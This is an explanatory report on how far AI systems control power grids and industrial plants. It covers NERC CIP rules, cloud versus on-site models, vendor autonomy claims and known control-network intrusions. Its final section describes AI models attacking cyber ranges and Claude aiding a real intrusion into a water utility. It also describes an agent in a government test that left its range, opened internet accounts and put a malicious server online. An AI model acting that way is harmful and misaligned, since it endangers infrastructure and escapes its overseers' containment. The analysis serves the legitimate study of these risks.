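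A firewall that blocks all incoming connections doesn't necessarily prevent cloud control. A program at the plant can open an outgoing connection once a minute, request any new turbine setpoint from the cloud, and receive it over the same connection. The firewall's log would show only outgoing connections, even though a cloud system was controlling the turbines.

A one-way gateway lets data leave the plant but physically prevents anything from being sent back. A single optical fibre connects a light source on the plant's side to a detector on the other, and there is no hardware for sending in the opposite direction. Most network software needs the receiver to confirm that data has arrived, so a program on the plant's side supplies the confirmations, and another program maintains a copy of the historian on the far side. The receiving side can't request lost data, so the gateway may send everything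 twice. The gateway also prevents the vendor's technicians from using the same connection to repair the system.

### Running the model on site

The owner can avoid a permanent return path by installing the model inside the control network. The vendor trains the model in the cloud on exported data. The plant's staff then bring in the finished file, check that it is the one the vendor made, and run it on a local server. The model computes setpoints on site, and the one-way gateway can still send out a record of its inputs and outputs so the vendor can check for drift.

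Running the model on site requires more hardware and local staff time, and the vendor can't fix a bad model quickly. Each update also briefly opens a route into the plant, since a corrupted file could carry a harmful model past every firewall. But staff can test a file for a month before they use it, which they can't do with a setpoint that arrives from the cloud every five minutes. A model small enough to run on one server is usually better kept on site. The cloud makes more sense for very large models, or for fleets of small sites that have no room or staff for a server.

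### The 15-minute test

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the binding cybersecurity rules for the North American bulk power system. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. The strictest requirements protect devices whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes of the time they were needed. This test ignores redundancy, so a device can meet it even if a backup would take over.

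| Model | What a bad output does | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead demand forecast | Leaves too few power stations running the next day | Probably not |
| Five-minute forecast that dispatch software uses automatically | Sends generators the wrong targets in the next run | Probably |
| Real-time advice to an operator | May lead the operator to make a mistake, or to miss a problem | Depends on how much the operator relies on it |
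| Model that writes generator setpoints | Changes the generators' output within minutes | Yes |

The test measures how soon harm occurs, regardless of its size. A bad day-ahead forecast can do more damage than many five-minute errors, but operators have hours to notice and correct it.

There is some disagreement about indirect control. Alrich, who has blogged about the CIP standards since 2013, argues in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?* that online software meets the definition only if it has a real-time effect on the grid. He takes this to imply a direct connection to a sensor or actuator. That seems too narrow, because the definition doesn't specify how the harm must occur, and a five-minute forecast can cause harm through the dispatch software.

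A tool that fails the test may still handle sensitive information, such as network diagrams that would help an attacker. Mejia's *Grid Transformation*, a summary from the Texas regional reliability organisation, lists CIP-011 and CIP-004 as the standards that apply when a company keeps such information in the cloud. A day-ahead forecasting tool that needs only weather and past demand might not handle any sensitive information.

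### Impact categories and 1,500 megawatts

One standard sorts systems that meet the test into three categories by how much their loss or misuse could affect the grid (FERC, 2026). High-impact systems include those in the control centres of reliability coordinators and large balancing authorities. A control centre for power stations is normally medium impact if it controls 1,500 MW or more in one interconnection. Most of the rest are low impact and have far fewer requirements.

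For example, a company that runs five 280 MW solar farms from one room controls 1,400 MW, which is low impact. If it adds a sixth, the total is 1,680 MW and the same software has to meet the medium-impact rules. Firestone explains in *Understanding NERC Impact Ratings and Compliance Timing for Generation Control Facilities* that a room controlling only one power station in the bulk system isn't a control centre under these rules, even if it also runs 18 smaller stations that don't belong to that system.

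The threshold can also apply to a learned optimiser inside a single plant. Suppose a station has four 500 MW units with separate controllers. Each controller can affect only 500 MW, so none reaches the threshold. An optimiser that writes setpoints for all four units can affect 2,000 MW, so the shared system would be medium impact. The owner could avoid this by installing a separate copy for each unit, but the copies might then be unable to coordinate the units, which may have been the reason for buying the optimiser.

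The categories work less well when companies share software. Ten companies that each control 1,400 MW would each have a low-impact control centre, but if they all used the same cloud model, one bad update could affect 14,000 MW. A vendor that only supplies the model probably wouldn't count as running a control centre, but one whose staff operated the power stations might, since Firestone notes that the definition depends on the tasks performed and not on registration.

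### Access, changes and retraining

At medium- and high-impact sites, critical systems sit inside an electronic security perimeter. Network traffic may enter or leave only at identified points, and the company must record a reason for each connection it permits. Anyone connecting from outside must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a code from a separate device.

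These login rules apply to people, because the CIP definition of interactive remote access excludes automatic communication between systems. A cloud model that sends a setpoint every five minutes therefore doesn't have to enter a code. The company must still justify the connection, and it must be able to detect and cut off a vendor's active connections, including automatic ones. But the rules don't cover how large a change the model can make through a permitted connection.

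The change-management standard, CIP-010, requires the company to keep a record of each covered system's software (including custom software), open ports and security patches. Installing a retrained model probably counts as a software change, but the standard doesn't mention models, so a company might argue that a new file of learned parameters is only data, like a new table of setpoints. If the new model does count as a change, the company has to authorise it, work out beforehand which security controls it could affect, check afterwards that they still work, and update the record within 30 days. For a high-impact system, the company also has to test the change first, usually on equipment set up like the real system.

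These checks only cover security, so a retrained model could choose worse setpoints than the old one and still pass, as long as it didn't open a port or weaken a login. Investigators could at least use the CIP-010 records to find the date the model changed. A model that learned continuously would fit the standard very badly, because its owner could never finish recording the current version.

The supply-chain standard, CIP-013, has a similar limit. It requires companies to plan for risks from suppliers, including procedures for reporting security incidents and checking that software is genuine. Those checks might catch a model file that somebody altered on the way to the plant, but they wouldn't catch a genuine model that the vendor trained on data from a faulty sensor.

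These standards restrict where a system sits, who can reach it, how the owner changes it and what happens to its information, but none requires a person to approve a model's decisions. A learned controller with full authority over a generator could comply if it ran on a properly managed server inside the perimeter, while a cloud assistant with no authority could be harder to approve if it needed live access to the control system. CIP limits AI control mostly by making some connections expensive to bring into compliance, and a company that installs the model locally avoids most of that expense.

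### Why rules about devices don't fit the cloud

NERC filed the first CIP standards with FERC in 2006, when utilities owned the computers that ran their control rooms. The standards still require each company to identify every "programmable electronic device" that matters, then protect it, patch it and control physical access to it.

A cloud customer usually can't make that list. The provider may start a small program when a request arrives, run it for two seconds on whichever machine is free, and then delete it. A model that runs every five minutes could use 288 different machines in a day, and the customer never learns which ones. The customer also can't lock the room or patch the hardware. NERC (2024) acknowledges that the reliance on physical assets prevents compliant cloud use for some systems. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* describes three cloud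 activities as effectively forbidden at medium- and high-impact sites, even though no CIP requirement forbids them.

Storing information in the cloud has been easier since January 2024, when revised standards explicitly allowed it. But in *NERC takes the first step toward the cloud*, Alrich called it "all but impossible" to put a medium- or high-impact control system in the cloud and still comply with every requirement. Folkerth notes that companies with cloud-based control centres keep growing and are crossing the 1,500 MW threshold, at which point an arrangement that was acceptable at 1,400 MW becomes very hard to justify.

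The mismatch also affects security. Folkerth says that security software installed on a company's own computers is becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud versions, so a rule meant to protect the grid can leave it less protected. This is a good argument for letting utilities use cloud services to monitor their networks, but a much weaker one for letting those services send commands, because they don't need to send commands to monitor a network.

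FERC approved a partial modernisation of the CIP reliability standards in March 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) says that from 1 April 2028 eleven revised standards will accommodate virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers. NERC is dealing with third-party cloud services separately.

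### From CIP-016 to the 100 series

That separate effort is Project 2023-09. For most of 2025, its drafting team tried to fit cloud services into the existing standards and put the remaining issues in a new standard, CIP-016. Folkerth, a member of the team, reports that this needed too many changes to the old standards and that CIP-016 "would be huge". In August 2025 the team dropped that plan and decided to write a parallel set of standards, numbered from CIP-102 and known as the 100 series.

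In December 2025 the team published a white paper on the idea. It received 45 sets of comments on behalf of about 85 companies. The comments were mostly favourable, though many commenters objected to keeping two sets of standards forever, and some asked for field trials before final approval.

The new standards set objectives and let the company choose how to meet them. For example, a standard might require a company to control who can change a system, but not specify a firewall or a type of login. The company would describe its methods in a system security plan. According to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a white paper from a firm that sells compliance training, a senior manager or a delegate would have to approve the plan at least every 15 months.

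Supporters call the 100 series optional, which is true for equipment on a company's own premises. A company could leave its EMS under the old standards and use the new ones elsewhere. But in Folkerth's account, any covered system with a cloud component would have to use the 100 series, including one that lets a cloud model write setpoints.

The 15-minute test would stay almost the same, but it would apply to "cyber services or systems" instead of devices, wherever they run. The day-ahead forecaster would probably still not be covered, while the model that writes setpoints would be, even in a distant data centre. The owner would then have to show compliance with the security objectives, partly with evidence that only the cloud provider has. In *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises power companies, expects contracts to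 become much more important for this reason. They may need to cover audit rights, logs, subcontractors and notice of changes. For a learned model, notice of changes should include retraining, since a vendor could otherwise replace the model that runs a generator without telling the generator's owner.

Alrich's main objection is that the drafts don't define "service" or "system". He expects companies and auditors to invent their own definitions, as they did with "programmable" after NERC approved an earlier version of the standards without defining it. Cloud software often contains hundreds of components, and an auditor might want to count each one. The problem is worse for a learned model, because the service might be only the program that calculates setpoints, or it might include the weather feed, the stored training data and the software that retrains the model. If the definition excludes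 retraining, the rules would not cover the most important changes to the model.

NERC opened four draft standards for informal comment from 8 July to 21 August 2026. They cover governance, system protection, the supply chain and how to identify systems. In March the team planned to seek permission for a first ballot in September, but Alrich reports that it now expects no ballot before early 2027. Morgan Lewis gives the end of 2027 as the target for finishing the project, and Alrich doubts that companies will be using the standards before 2030.

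In the meantime, utilities have voluntary advice. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) describes a 244-page guide that the US Department of Energy published on 1 December 2026 for energy companies considering cloud services for OT. The guide separates the provider's security tasks from the customer's and treats a decision not to use the cloud as legitimate. But it says it isn't intended for regulatory use, and its main text mentions CIP only once, so following it won't settle a dispute with an auditor.

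### The equipment outside the stricter rules

NERC's roadmap found that "the bulk" of the OT used for generation, transmission and balancing now lies outside the medium- and high-impact rules, though its findings don't give a percentage. It also found that the share of grid assets these rules cover is still shrinking. Large power stations are retiring, and many smaller solar, wind and battery sites are replacing them.

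Low-impact sites do have some rules. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) reports that FERC extended controls on vendors' remote access to cover these sites in March 2023. Another FERC rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 24 March, concerns CIP-003-11, which adds three protections against a coordinated attack on many small sites: authenticating remote users, protecting their login details in transit and detecting malicious communications.

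The new standard still doesn't require remote users of low-impact sites to give a second proof of identity, although NERC suggests it. The roadmap recommends making it compulsory. A team started work on this in May 2026, according to *CIP Roadmap*, a presentation by a NERC manager (Buchanan, 2026).

The roadmap lists aggregators of customer devices, car chargers and large electricity users among the equipment with no CIP requirements. A program that could switch 200,000 home batteries at once would therefore not be subject to the rules that apply to a control centre for two ordinary power stations. Cloud control is also easiest to set up for this kind of equipment.

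The roadmap also questions whether conventional control signals are safe. Utilities often send SCADA readings and automatic generation control signals over lines leased from telephone companies, using old protocols that lack encryption. The CIP standard on encrypted links covers traffic between control centres, but not between a control centre and a power station. A utility could therefore spend months justifying a cloud model's connection while still sending unencrypted commands to its generators over leased lines.

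Industry considers some of these problems more pressing than AI. NERC's 2025 survey of security risks received 88 responses. In the ranking that Buchanan presents, supply chains came first, cloud compromise eighth and attacks on AI tools eighteenth out of 21. Nearly half the respondents complained that there were too many risks to rank, which makes the lower rankings less reliable.

### Pipelines and European grids

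US pipelines had no comparable binding rules until after the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021. Ransomware struck the company's business computers, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution because it couldn't be sure that its control network was separate enough to keep running. The shutdown, which didn't require the attackers to reach any pipeline equipment, caused fuel shortages across the south-eastern United States.

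The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, responded with emergency directives for the most important pipeline companies. The July 2022 version requires them to divide their networks so that OT can keep operating safely when the business network is compromised, and vice versa. Each company proposes its own methods for the TSA to approve. This approach resembles the 100 series more than the existing CIP standards, and it suits a pipeline whose compressor optimiser runs in the cloud. The company would have to show that the compressors could keep running safely without the optimiser.

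The EU's 2024 network code on cybersecurity applies to electricity businesses whose failure could disrupt power flows between countries. It uses an impact score to sort them into high-impact and critical-impact groups, with stricter controls for the critical-impact group. It can also place duties on critical technology suppliers, whereas CIP holds the power company legally responsible and leaves it to bind its suppliers by contract. The difference could matter for a cloud model that many utilities share. Like CIP and the TSA's directives, the code covers security and doesn't specify whether software or a person should choose a setpoint.

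Many security specialists now prefer zero trust, in which a system checks the identity and permission of every request, even one from inside its own network. Folkerth summarises the idea as "identity is the new perimeter". Zero trust suits a cloud model well, since the DCS could reject any setpoint that lacked the model's own credentials or fell outside the owner's range. But many old controllers carry out any correctly formatted command and can't check who sent it. A plant with such controllers has to put a newer device in front of them to make these checks, or continue to rely on network separation.

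### How often separation fails

The best-known figures on network separation date from May 2011, when an official from the US Department of Homeland Security told Congress that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his teams had never found a control network fully separate from the business network. They found 11 direct connections on average and as many as 250. Those companies may not have been typical, and some of the connections were probably deliberate and well protected. But the teams also reported links that the owners hadn't known about, which no security plan would have covered.

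More recent evidence shows that remote access is common, but doesn't measure how often it causes problems. NERC collected data showing that a large portion of power stations, and perhaps nearly all new ones, allow it. Often the connection belongs to a manufacturer or an outside operator that isn't registered with NERC, and many of these connections don't require a second proof of identity. At Colonial, the attackers got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The water utilities that lost control of their PLCs in the summer of 2026 had left them directly reachable from the internet.

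To check whether a cloud model can only give advice, an owner can try sending a harmless setpoint change from the model's cloud account during a planned outage and see whether the controller accepts it. This is a better test than relying on the network diagram.

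## Checking vendor claims of autonomous operation

An equipment owner can test whether a model's commands reach a controller, but a buyer, regulator or journalist usually has only the vendor's description. In that description, "autonomous" could mean that a program opens valves or that it writes reports overnight. Six questions help to distinguish the two.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
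| What does the software write to? | A report, a screen, a setpoint and a valve give it very different authority |
| Does a person approve each write? | This separates approved action from a closed loop |
| How many variables does it cover? | A plant can have hundreds of setpoints, and the software may choose only a few |
| What share of the time does it run in closed loop? | Operators may switch it off when conditions get difficult |
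| What happens outside its limits? | Conventional control may take over, or an operator may have to |
| Who measured the result? | A vendor can choose a flattering period or baseline |

Answering the first question requires tracing the output to where it is used. A forecast stored in a database may still affect equipment if dispatch software reads the database every five minutes.

Vendors often answer the second question by promising that the operator keeps "final authority". An operator has final authority over software that waits for a click before acting, but also over software that acts by itself until somebody switches it off.

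### Service factor and coverage

Two ratios answer the questions about time and variables:

$$\text{service factor} = \frac{\text{hours in closed loop}}{\text{hours available}} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{setpoints written}}{\text{all setpoints}}$$

Suppose a plant with 200 setpoints was available for 8,000 hours last year, and a learned controller wrote four of the setpoints for 6,000 of those hours. The controller's service factor is 75% and its coverage is 2%, so it chose 1.5% of the values across all setpoints and hours. A vendor might still advertise this plant as autonomous, and could truthfully add that the AI was in control three-quarters of the time.

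The service factor depends on which hours count as available. If the vendor leaves out 1,500 hours of start-ups and disturbances, when the controller was off, it rises from 75% to 92%. Those may be the hours when operators most needed help. The service factor also counts time when the controller was on but stuck at one of its limits, where a fixed setpoint would have done the same job.

Low figures aren't necessarily a bad sign. The learned controller at Yokkaichi moved only two valves, but those valves had a large effect on the column's steam use. BCOOLER had a service factor of about 50% during its trials because it alternated with the conventional rules.

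An owner can calculate both ratios from the plant's historian, provided it records when each controller was accepting outside setpoints. Published claims seldom include enough information to calculate them. For example, a banner from the software company XMPro advertises "3,400+" control loops and "15+ days" of autonomous operation. Fifteen days is 360 hours, or 4.5% of the example plant's year. The banner doesn't give the total number of loops or indicate whether all 3,400 ran autonomously for those 15 days.

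### One system, several grades

Vendors also describe autonomy with a single number, on scales like the one for self-driving cars. In *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, Wiese adapts the car scale for the equipment maker ABB. Levels 1 to 3 of the adapted scale don't require machine learning. Level 1 is ordinary control loops. At level 2, where Wiese places most plants, operators watch from a control room and step in when an alarm sounds. Level 3 is roughly a plant in continuous production with only a handful of service staff on site.

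Yokogawa's *What are autonomous operations?* lists levels from manual, through automated and semi-autonomous, to fully autonomous operations. Yokogawa's *What is IA2IA?* defines autonomy as requiring "learning and adaptive capabilities", a definition that suits the company because it sells learned controllers. Control Global's *Industrial autonomy* grades autonomy by who leads. Operators lead at levels 0 to 2, the system leads at levels 3 and 4, and level 5 needs no people.

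The table applies these definitions to systems described earlier. The grades are interpretations, not official ratings.

| System | Wiese's level | Control Global's level | Autonomous by Yokogawa's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller on a tank | 1 | 0 to 2 | No |
| Oseberg H, an empty platform that people operate remotely | About 3 | 0 to 2 | No |
| Learned controller at Yokkaichi | 2 | Probably 3 | Probably |
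| Model that only makes recommendations | Same as the plant without it | 0 to 2 | Probably not |

Wiese's scale ranks the unstaffed platform above the learned controller, while the other two scales rank it below. The platform ranks high on Wiese's scale because nobody works on site, but either software or a remote operator could be deciding when to open a valve.

Level 4 can mean different things even on two scales from the same company. In ABB's *5 potential levels of automation for the autonomous mine of the future*, a level 4 system learns from its past actions. Wiese's ABB scale requires only that people can safely stop paying attention in certain circumstances. A conventional controller that does not learn could therefore reach level 4 on Wiese's scale but not on the mining scale.

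Control Design's *The 6 levels of industrial autonomy* defines an autonomous control system more strictly, as one that responds to situations that nobody anticipated or programmed it to handle. A buyer would find this very hard to check, because engineers can't write a complete test for situations they haven't thought of.

Vendors are more cautious about the top of the scale. Yokogawa's *Symbiotic autonomy in the process industry* calls level 5 "highly idealised", and ABB calls it aspirational for mines. ABB's later article *Autonomous systems* says it is feasible that some industrial uses will reach level 4 or 5 before cars do, partly because mines and plants are fenced off.

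*Autonomy Capability Levels*, from England's road operator National Highways, is a better design because it grades machines separately on how they observe, understand, decide and act, and on responsibility. The scheme appears to be for construction machinery, but its approach would also suit industrial software. Software that only gives advice could score highly for observing and understanding but zero for acting, and a single overall score would hide the difference.

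### Emerson's agents

Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents in July for Ovation, its control system for power and water plants. The agents do analysis. Emerson says they "work autonomously in the background", which here means that they start analysing without anyone asking them a question. One agent finds out why a turbine's start-up sequence has stalled, and another picks out the most important alarms when many go off at once. A third identifies badly tuned control loops and recommends changes for engineers to review.

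Emerson says in *What Is AI-Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* that the AI "does not control the process directly" and sits alongside the control loop. Emerson's agents are therefore mostly advisory.

The July announcement leaves some doubt because it also describes the agents as "taking action with human approval". If an operator's click sends a command the agent prepared, the system counts as approved action and has a working path to the equipment. If the operator has to make the change separately, the system may have no such path. Emerson plans 28 more agents and a tool that lets customers design their own, so the distinction will matter more as the range grows.

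The evidence of benefit is limited. Emerson describes one diagnosis that took seconds instead of hours and one fault that an agent detected early, but it doesn't name either site.

### OATI's "Autonomy Agent"

In *AI for grid operators*, OATI lists an "Autonomy Agent" and promises "full operator-in-the-loop autonomy", which is nearly a contradiction. The fullest description is in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, an OATI executive. The autonomous agents at CAISO, the Californian grid operator, combine analysis, monitoring and advice about equipment outages. An event or a coordinating program can start them. Khuhro doesn't describe them sending commands to generators or breakers.

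According to OATI's *AI in the control room*, the software moved from a pilot to CAISO's live outage management system on 24 June 2026, and CAISO's staff keep final authority over outage approvals. That is advisory mode, although OATI's material doesn't rule out the agents changing records in the outage system.

CAISO reports that the software analyses more than 500 outage requests in under eight minutes each night. That speed is convenient for staff, who together spend around 40 hours a day reviewing requests, but it doesn't show how often the software misses a dangerous combination of outages. Khuhro says an industry panel advised comparing AI with established methods for this reason, but gives no results from such a comparison.

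OATI also claims to have deployed "the first AI into real-time power grid operations". That is doubtful unless "AI" has a narrow meaning, because a commercial relay used a small neural network by 2023 and State Grid's prototype in Jiangsu was reading live grid data by 2020. OATI could more easily defend a claim about generative AI in outage management.

### Enline's percentages

Enline's assistant for distribution control rooms, which recommends actions to an operator, has the most performance figures. A Eurelectric page lists a 40–65% reduction in decision time, up to 60% fewer voltage violations and up to 22% less curtailment of small generators and similar equipment. The page doesn't give a baseline or identify who measured the results.

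The phrase "up to" makes the figures especially hard to use. If violations on one feeder fell from ten a month to four, "up to 60% fewer" would be true even if nothing changed on fifty other feeders. Since operators decide what to do, any improvement in voltage depends on their actions as well as the software's advice.

Enline's rollout plan goes from shadow running to a pilot of "assisted operation" and then to commercial use, with no closed-loop stage. Enline also plans to automate "the operator feedback loop", which probably means collecting operators' comments and corrections automatically, not closed-loop control.

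### Siemens Energy's one-button start-up

Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER's *No Boots on Deck?* that AI has brought the "one-button start-up" closer to reality. His main example is Aker BP's Yggdrasil, where Siemens Energy supplies the control systems. One-button start-up is still an ambition there. The AI that the two companies are developing gives planners and operators alerts, priority lists and shift plans. Koch calls fully autonomous operation "a long-term vision".

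Single-button start-up wouldn't require AI, because the start-up sequences planned for Yggdrasil are conventional automation. The operator approves all the steps of such a sequence at the start, and the software then moves the equipment without further approval.

A less prominent product in the same article could have more control over equipment. Siemens Energy's energy management software uses AI to forecast market prices and wind and solar output. Koch describes it as helping operators decide how much to generate. If a customer sends the resulting schedule to the generators automatically, the forecasts indirectly control the generators.

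Koch and Wiese disagree about how large a role AI should have in plant control. Koch argues that software which gives a slightly different answer each time is a risk in a process plant, so AI should support conventional control. Wiese questions whether a plant with thousands of control loops is predictable as a whole, and expects AI to replace today's distributed control systems. He suggests that AI with a 99% success rate would come close to conventional control. That standard seems far too low, because a controller that makes one decision a minute would get about 14 wrong every day.

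### Honeywell and Borouge

Honeywell sells one product that clearly assists operators and has announced another that may make some decisions for them. In March, Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Operations Assistant, which helps operators foresee and respond to trouble. Chevron and TotalEnergies had piloted it.

Three months later, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, which makes "recommendations and automated decisions". The announcement describes "industry-first AI autonomous operations" at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates. It also calls the project a proof of concept. ERP Today's *Honeywell Pushes Industrial AI into Control Rooms and OT Cybersecurity* reports that Borouge is using the project to assess the potential of autonomous operations.

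The one result in Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* (2026) is that the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms in several pilots. That could be enough time to prevent a shutdown, but the average measures forecasting rather than control, and it doesn't show how many predictions were wrong.

The language about control is stronger here than in the other four cases. Hydrocarbon Engineering describes AI models that "proactively act on behalf of the operator" to help resolve anomalies, which suggests a closed loop for at least some actions. But an "automated decision" could be a change to a reactor's temperature or a choice of which alarm to show first. A list of the setpoints the software is allowed to change at Ruwais, and the hours during which it changed them without approval, would show how autonomously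 it operates.

Borouge's chief operating officer calls the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations. However, a learned controller had already run a column that makes a petrochemical at Yokkaichi for 35 days in 2022. Borouge may mean that its project is the first attempt to automate the work of a control room, which would be a larger task than adjusting two valves, as the Yokkaichi controller did.

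### Errors in both directions

NERC found that some tools sold as AI used simpler statistics, while some users did not know that their tools used machine learning. A survey of AI use would therefore wrongly include some tools and miss others. Whether a tool is labelled AI or statistics also doesn't show how much control it has. A simple statistical formula that sets a generator's output has more control than a neural network that summarises outage requests.

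Claims can overstate or understate a system's autonomy. Vendors have a reason to overstate it, since "autonomous" sounds more advanced than "advisory". Owners may have reasons not to disclose real closed-loop control. A battery trader might not want competitors to know how its software works, and a utility might worry about helping attackers or attracting questions from its regulator.

Technical language can also understate a system's authority. Luo and colleagues called BCOOLER's closed-loop commands "recommendations", so a reader who searched their paper only for the word "autonomous" could misclassify one of the best documented examples of learned control.

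These errors can partly cancel in a total even when the count is wrong about many individual plants. In a hypothetical group of 100 plants, 20 advertise autonomous AI, but only five of those run it in closed loop. Another eight run it in closed loop without advertising it. Counting advertisements gives 20 plants when the true number is 13. The total is off by only seven, but the count misclassifies 23 plants and includes only five of the 13 where AI controls the equipment.

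New York's inquiry could have the same problem if utilities rely on product labels to decide what to disclose. They would get a more reliable list by starting from the equipment and identifying every program that can write a setpoint or that supplies values to such a program. They could then ask the vendors how each program determines its output.

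## Intrusion as a way around granted authority

An owner can restrict a model to giving advice and block every route from it to the equipment. That doesn't stop some other AI system from breaking into the control network, with or without a human attacker directing it. Some people conclude that granted authority hardly matters. In premises, the argument is:

1. A capable AI system could break into the networks that control physical equipment.
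2. Access to those networks gives control of the equipment.
3. Therefore, the authority that operators grant to AI systems doesn't limit what such a system could do.

Control of a grid can mean anything from opening a breaker once, which is enough to cause an outage, to keeping the grid running for months in a way its operators don't want, which is much harder. Evidence that intruders can open breakers doesn't show that they could sustain that kind of control.

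### Breaking into test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes another range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

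In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It never finished Cooling Tower, but because it got stuck in the office-network part, the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

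Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% rate would show that the attack is possible, though only on a network that nobody defends.

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run plant. The networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with access that a real intruder would have to gain first. The model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off a security alert. If each attempt at an attack succeeds 30% of the time, an intruder who can retry freely has an 83% chance of succeeding within five attempts. If each failure also has a 50% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the intruder out, the chance of ever succeeding drops to 46%, even with unlimited attempts. Good defenders would also lower the 30% success rate of each attempt.

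AISI doesn't claim to know whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful tests now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

But many real sites aren't well defended, as the attacks on US water utilities in the summer of 2026 showed. The models are also improving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, although AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more to measure them with. AI systems could probably break into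 poorly protected control networks, but whether they could break into well-protected ones is an open question.

### AI systems on real networks

In January 2026 an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to break into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The attack was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, reports that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data.

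Claude found a server that linked the office network to operational technology (OT) and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had not set out to attack OT. Claude's attempts to get into the server failed. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign and saw no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT network.

AI seems to have affected the attack's speed and choice of target more than its methods. Claude recognised the server's importance within hours, considerably faster than a person usually would. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers understand office networks than OT, and that AI can supply the missing knowledge. But Dragos had not seen AI give attackers any new capability specific to industrial equipment, or seen autonomous AI disrupt infrastructure. These findings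 are fairly credible because Dragos sells OT monitoring and would benefit from a more alarming conclusion.

AI agents have also acted on real systems during tests that were supposed to stay on a cyber range. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes one such case at AISI in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six internet service providers and put a malicious server on the public internet. The attack failed because of how the agent had set up the server. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and AISI ended the runs. These were ordinary internet services, not OT, so the case is better evidence of how well developers contain their agents than of how safe power stations are.

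### What intruders have done with access

People have been breaking into control networks for years, so there is better evidence about what access makes possible. None of the attacks below is known to have depended on AI.

On 23 December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian distribution companies remotely opened breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) says more than 50 substations were affected. The attackers also disabled computers to slow the recovery. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports in *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* that staff went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored all service within three to six hours. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which relies mainly on interviews with company staff,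 says the companies were still operating under constraints after power was restored.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, recommends measuring an outage by its size and duration. If every customer had been without power for the full six hours, the total would be 1.35 million customer-hours. A storm that cut off the same number of customers for two days would cause eight times as many customer-hours of outage.

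A year later, attackers opened the breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. This time software delivered the commands semi-autonomously, according to *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), so an automated attack on a grid doesn't require a learned model. SecurityWeek reports that power returned after just over an hour. The attack was more dangerous than the short outage suggests. Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, probably to expose equipment to physical damage, but that this part of the attack failed.

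In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, in an attack known as Triton. It is the most worrying case because the safety instrumented system is supposed to work when everything else has failed. The safety system shut down part of the plant in June and again on 4 August, and E&E News reports that the plant then stayed down for more than a week. Control-room engineers had seen nothing unusual before the August shutdown. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that the controllers went into a safe shutdown when a check of their code failed.

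The intruders at Petro Rabigh had compromised at least six safety controllers, and investigators believed they could have taken over the rest of the plant. They could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in programming mode, a setting NIST advises against. Sources told E&E News that the attackers apparently didn't mean to cause a shutdown and were waiting for a better moment. They were therefore discovered largely because of a mistake in their software, and a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden.

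In February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the sodium hydroxide setpoint jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and changed it back at once, before it could affect customers. The county sheriff announced an intrusion, but the event may not have been an attack. A former city manager later blamed an employee's mistake, and the FBI could not confirm that anybody had broken in. Either way, the case shows how easily an alert operator can reverse a bad setpoint.

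At Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over a PLC at a station that maintained water pressure for two townships. Staff switched the station to manual operation, and customers did not lose water.

### Poland, December 2025

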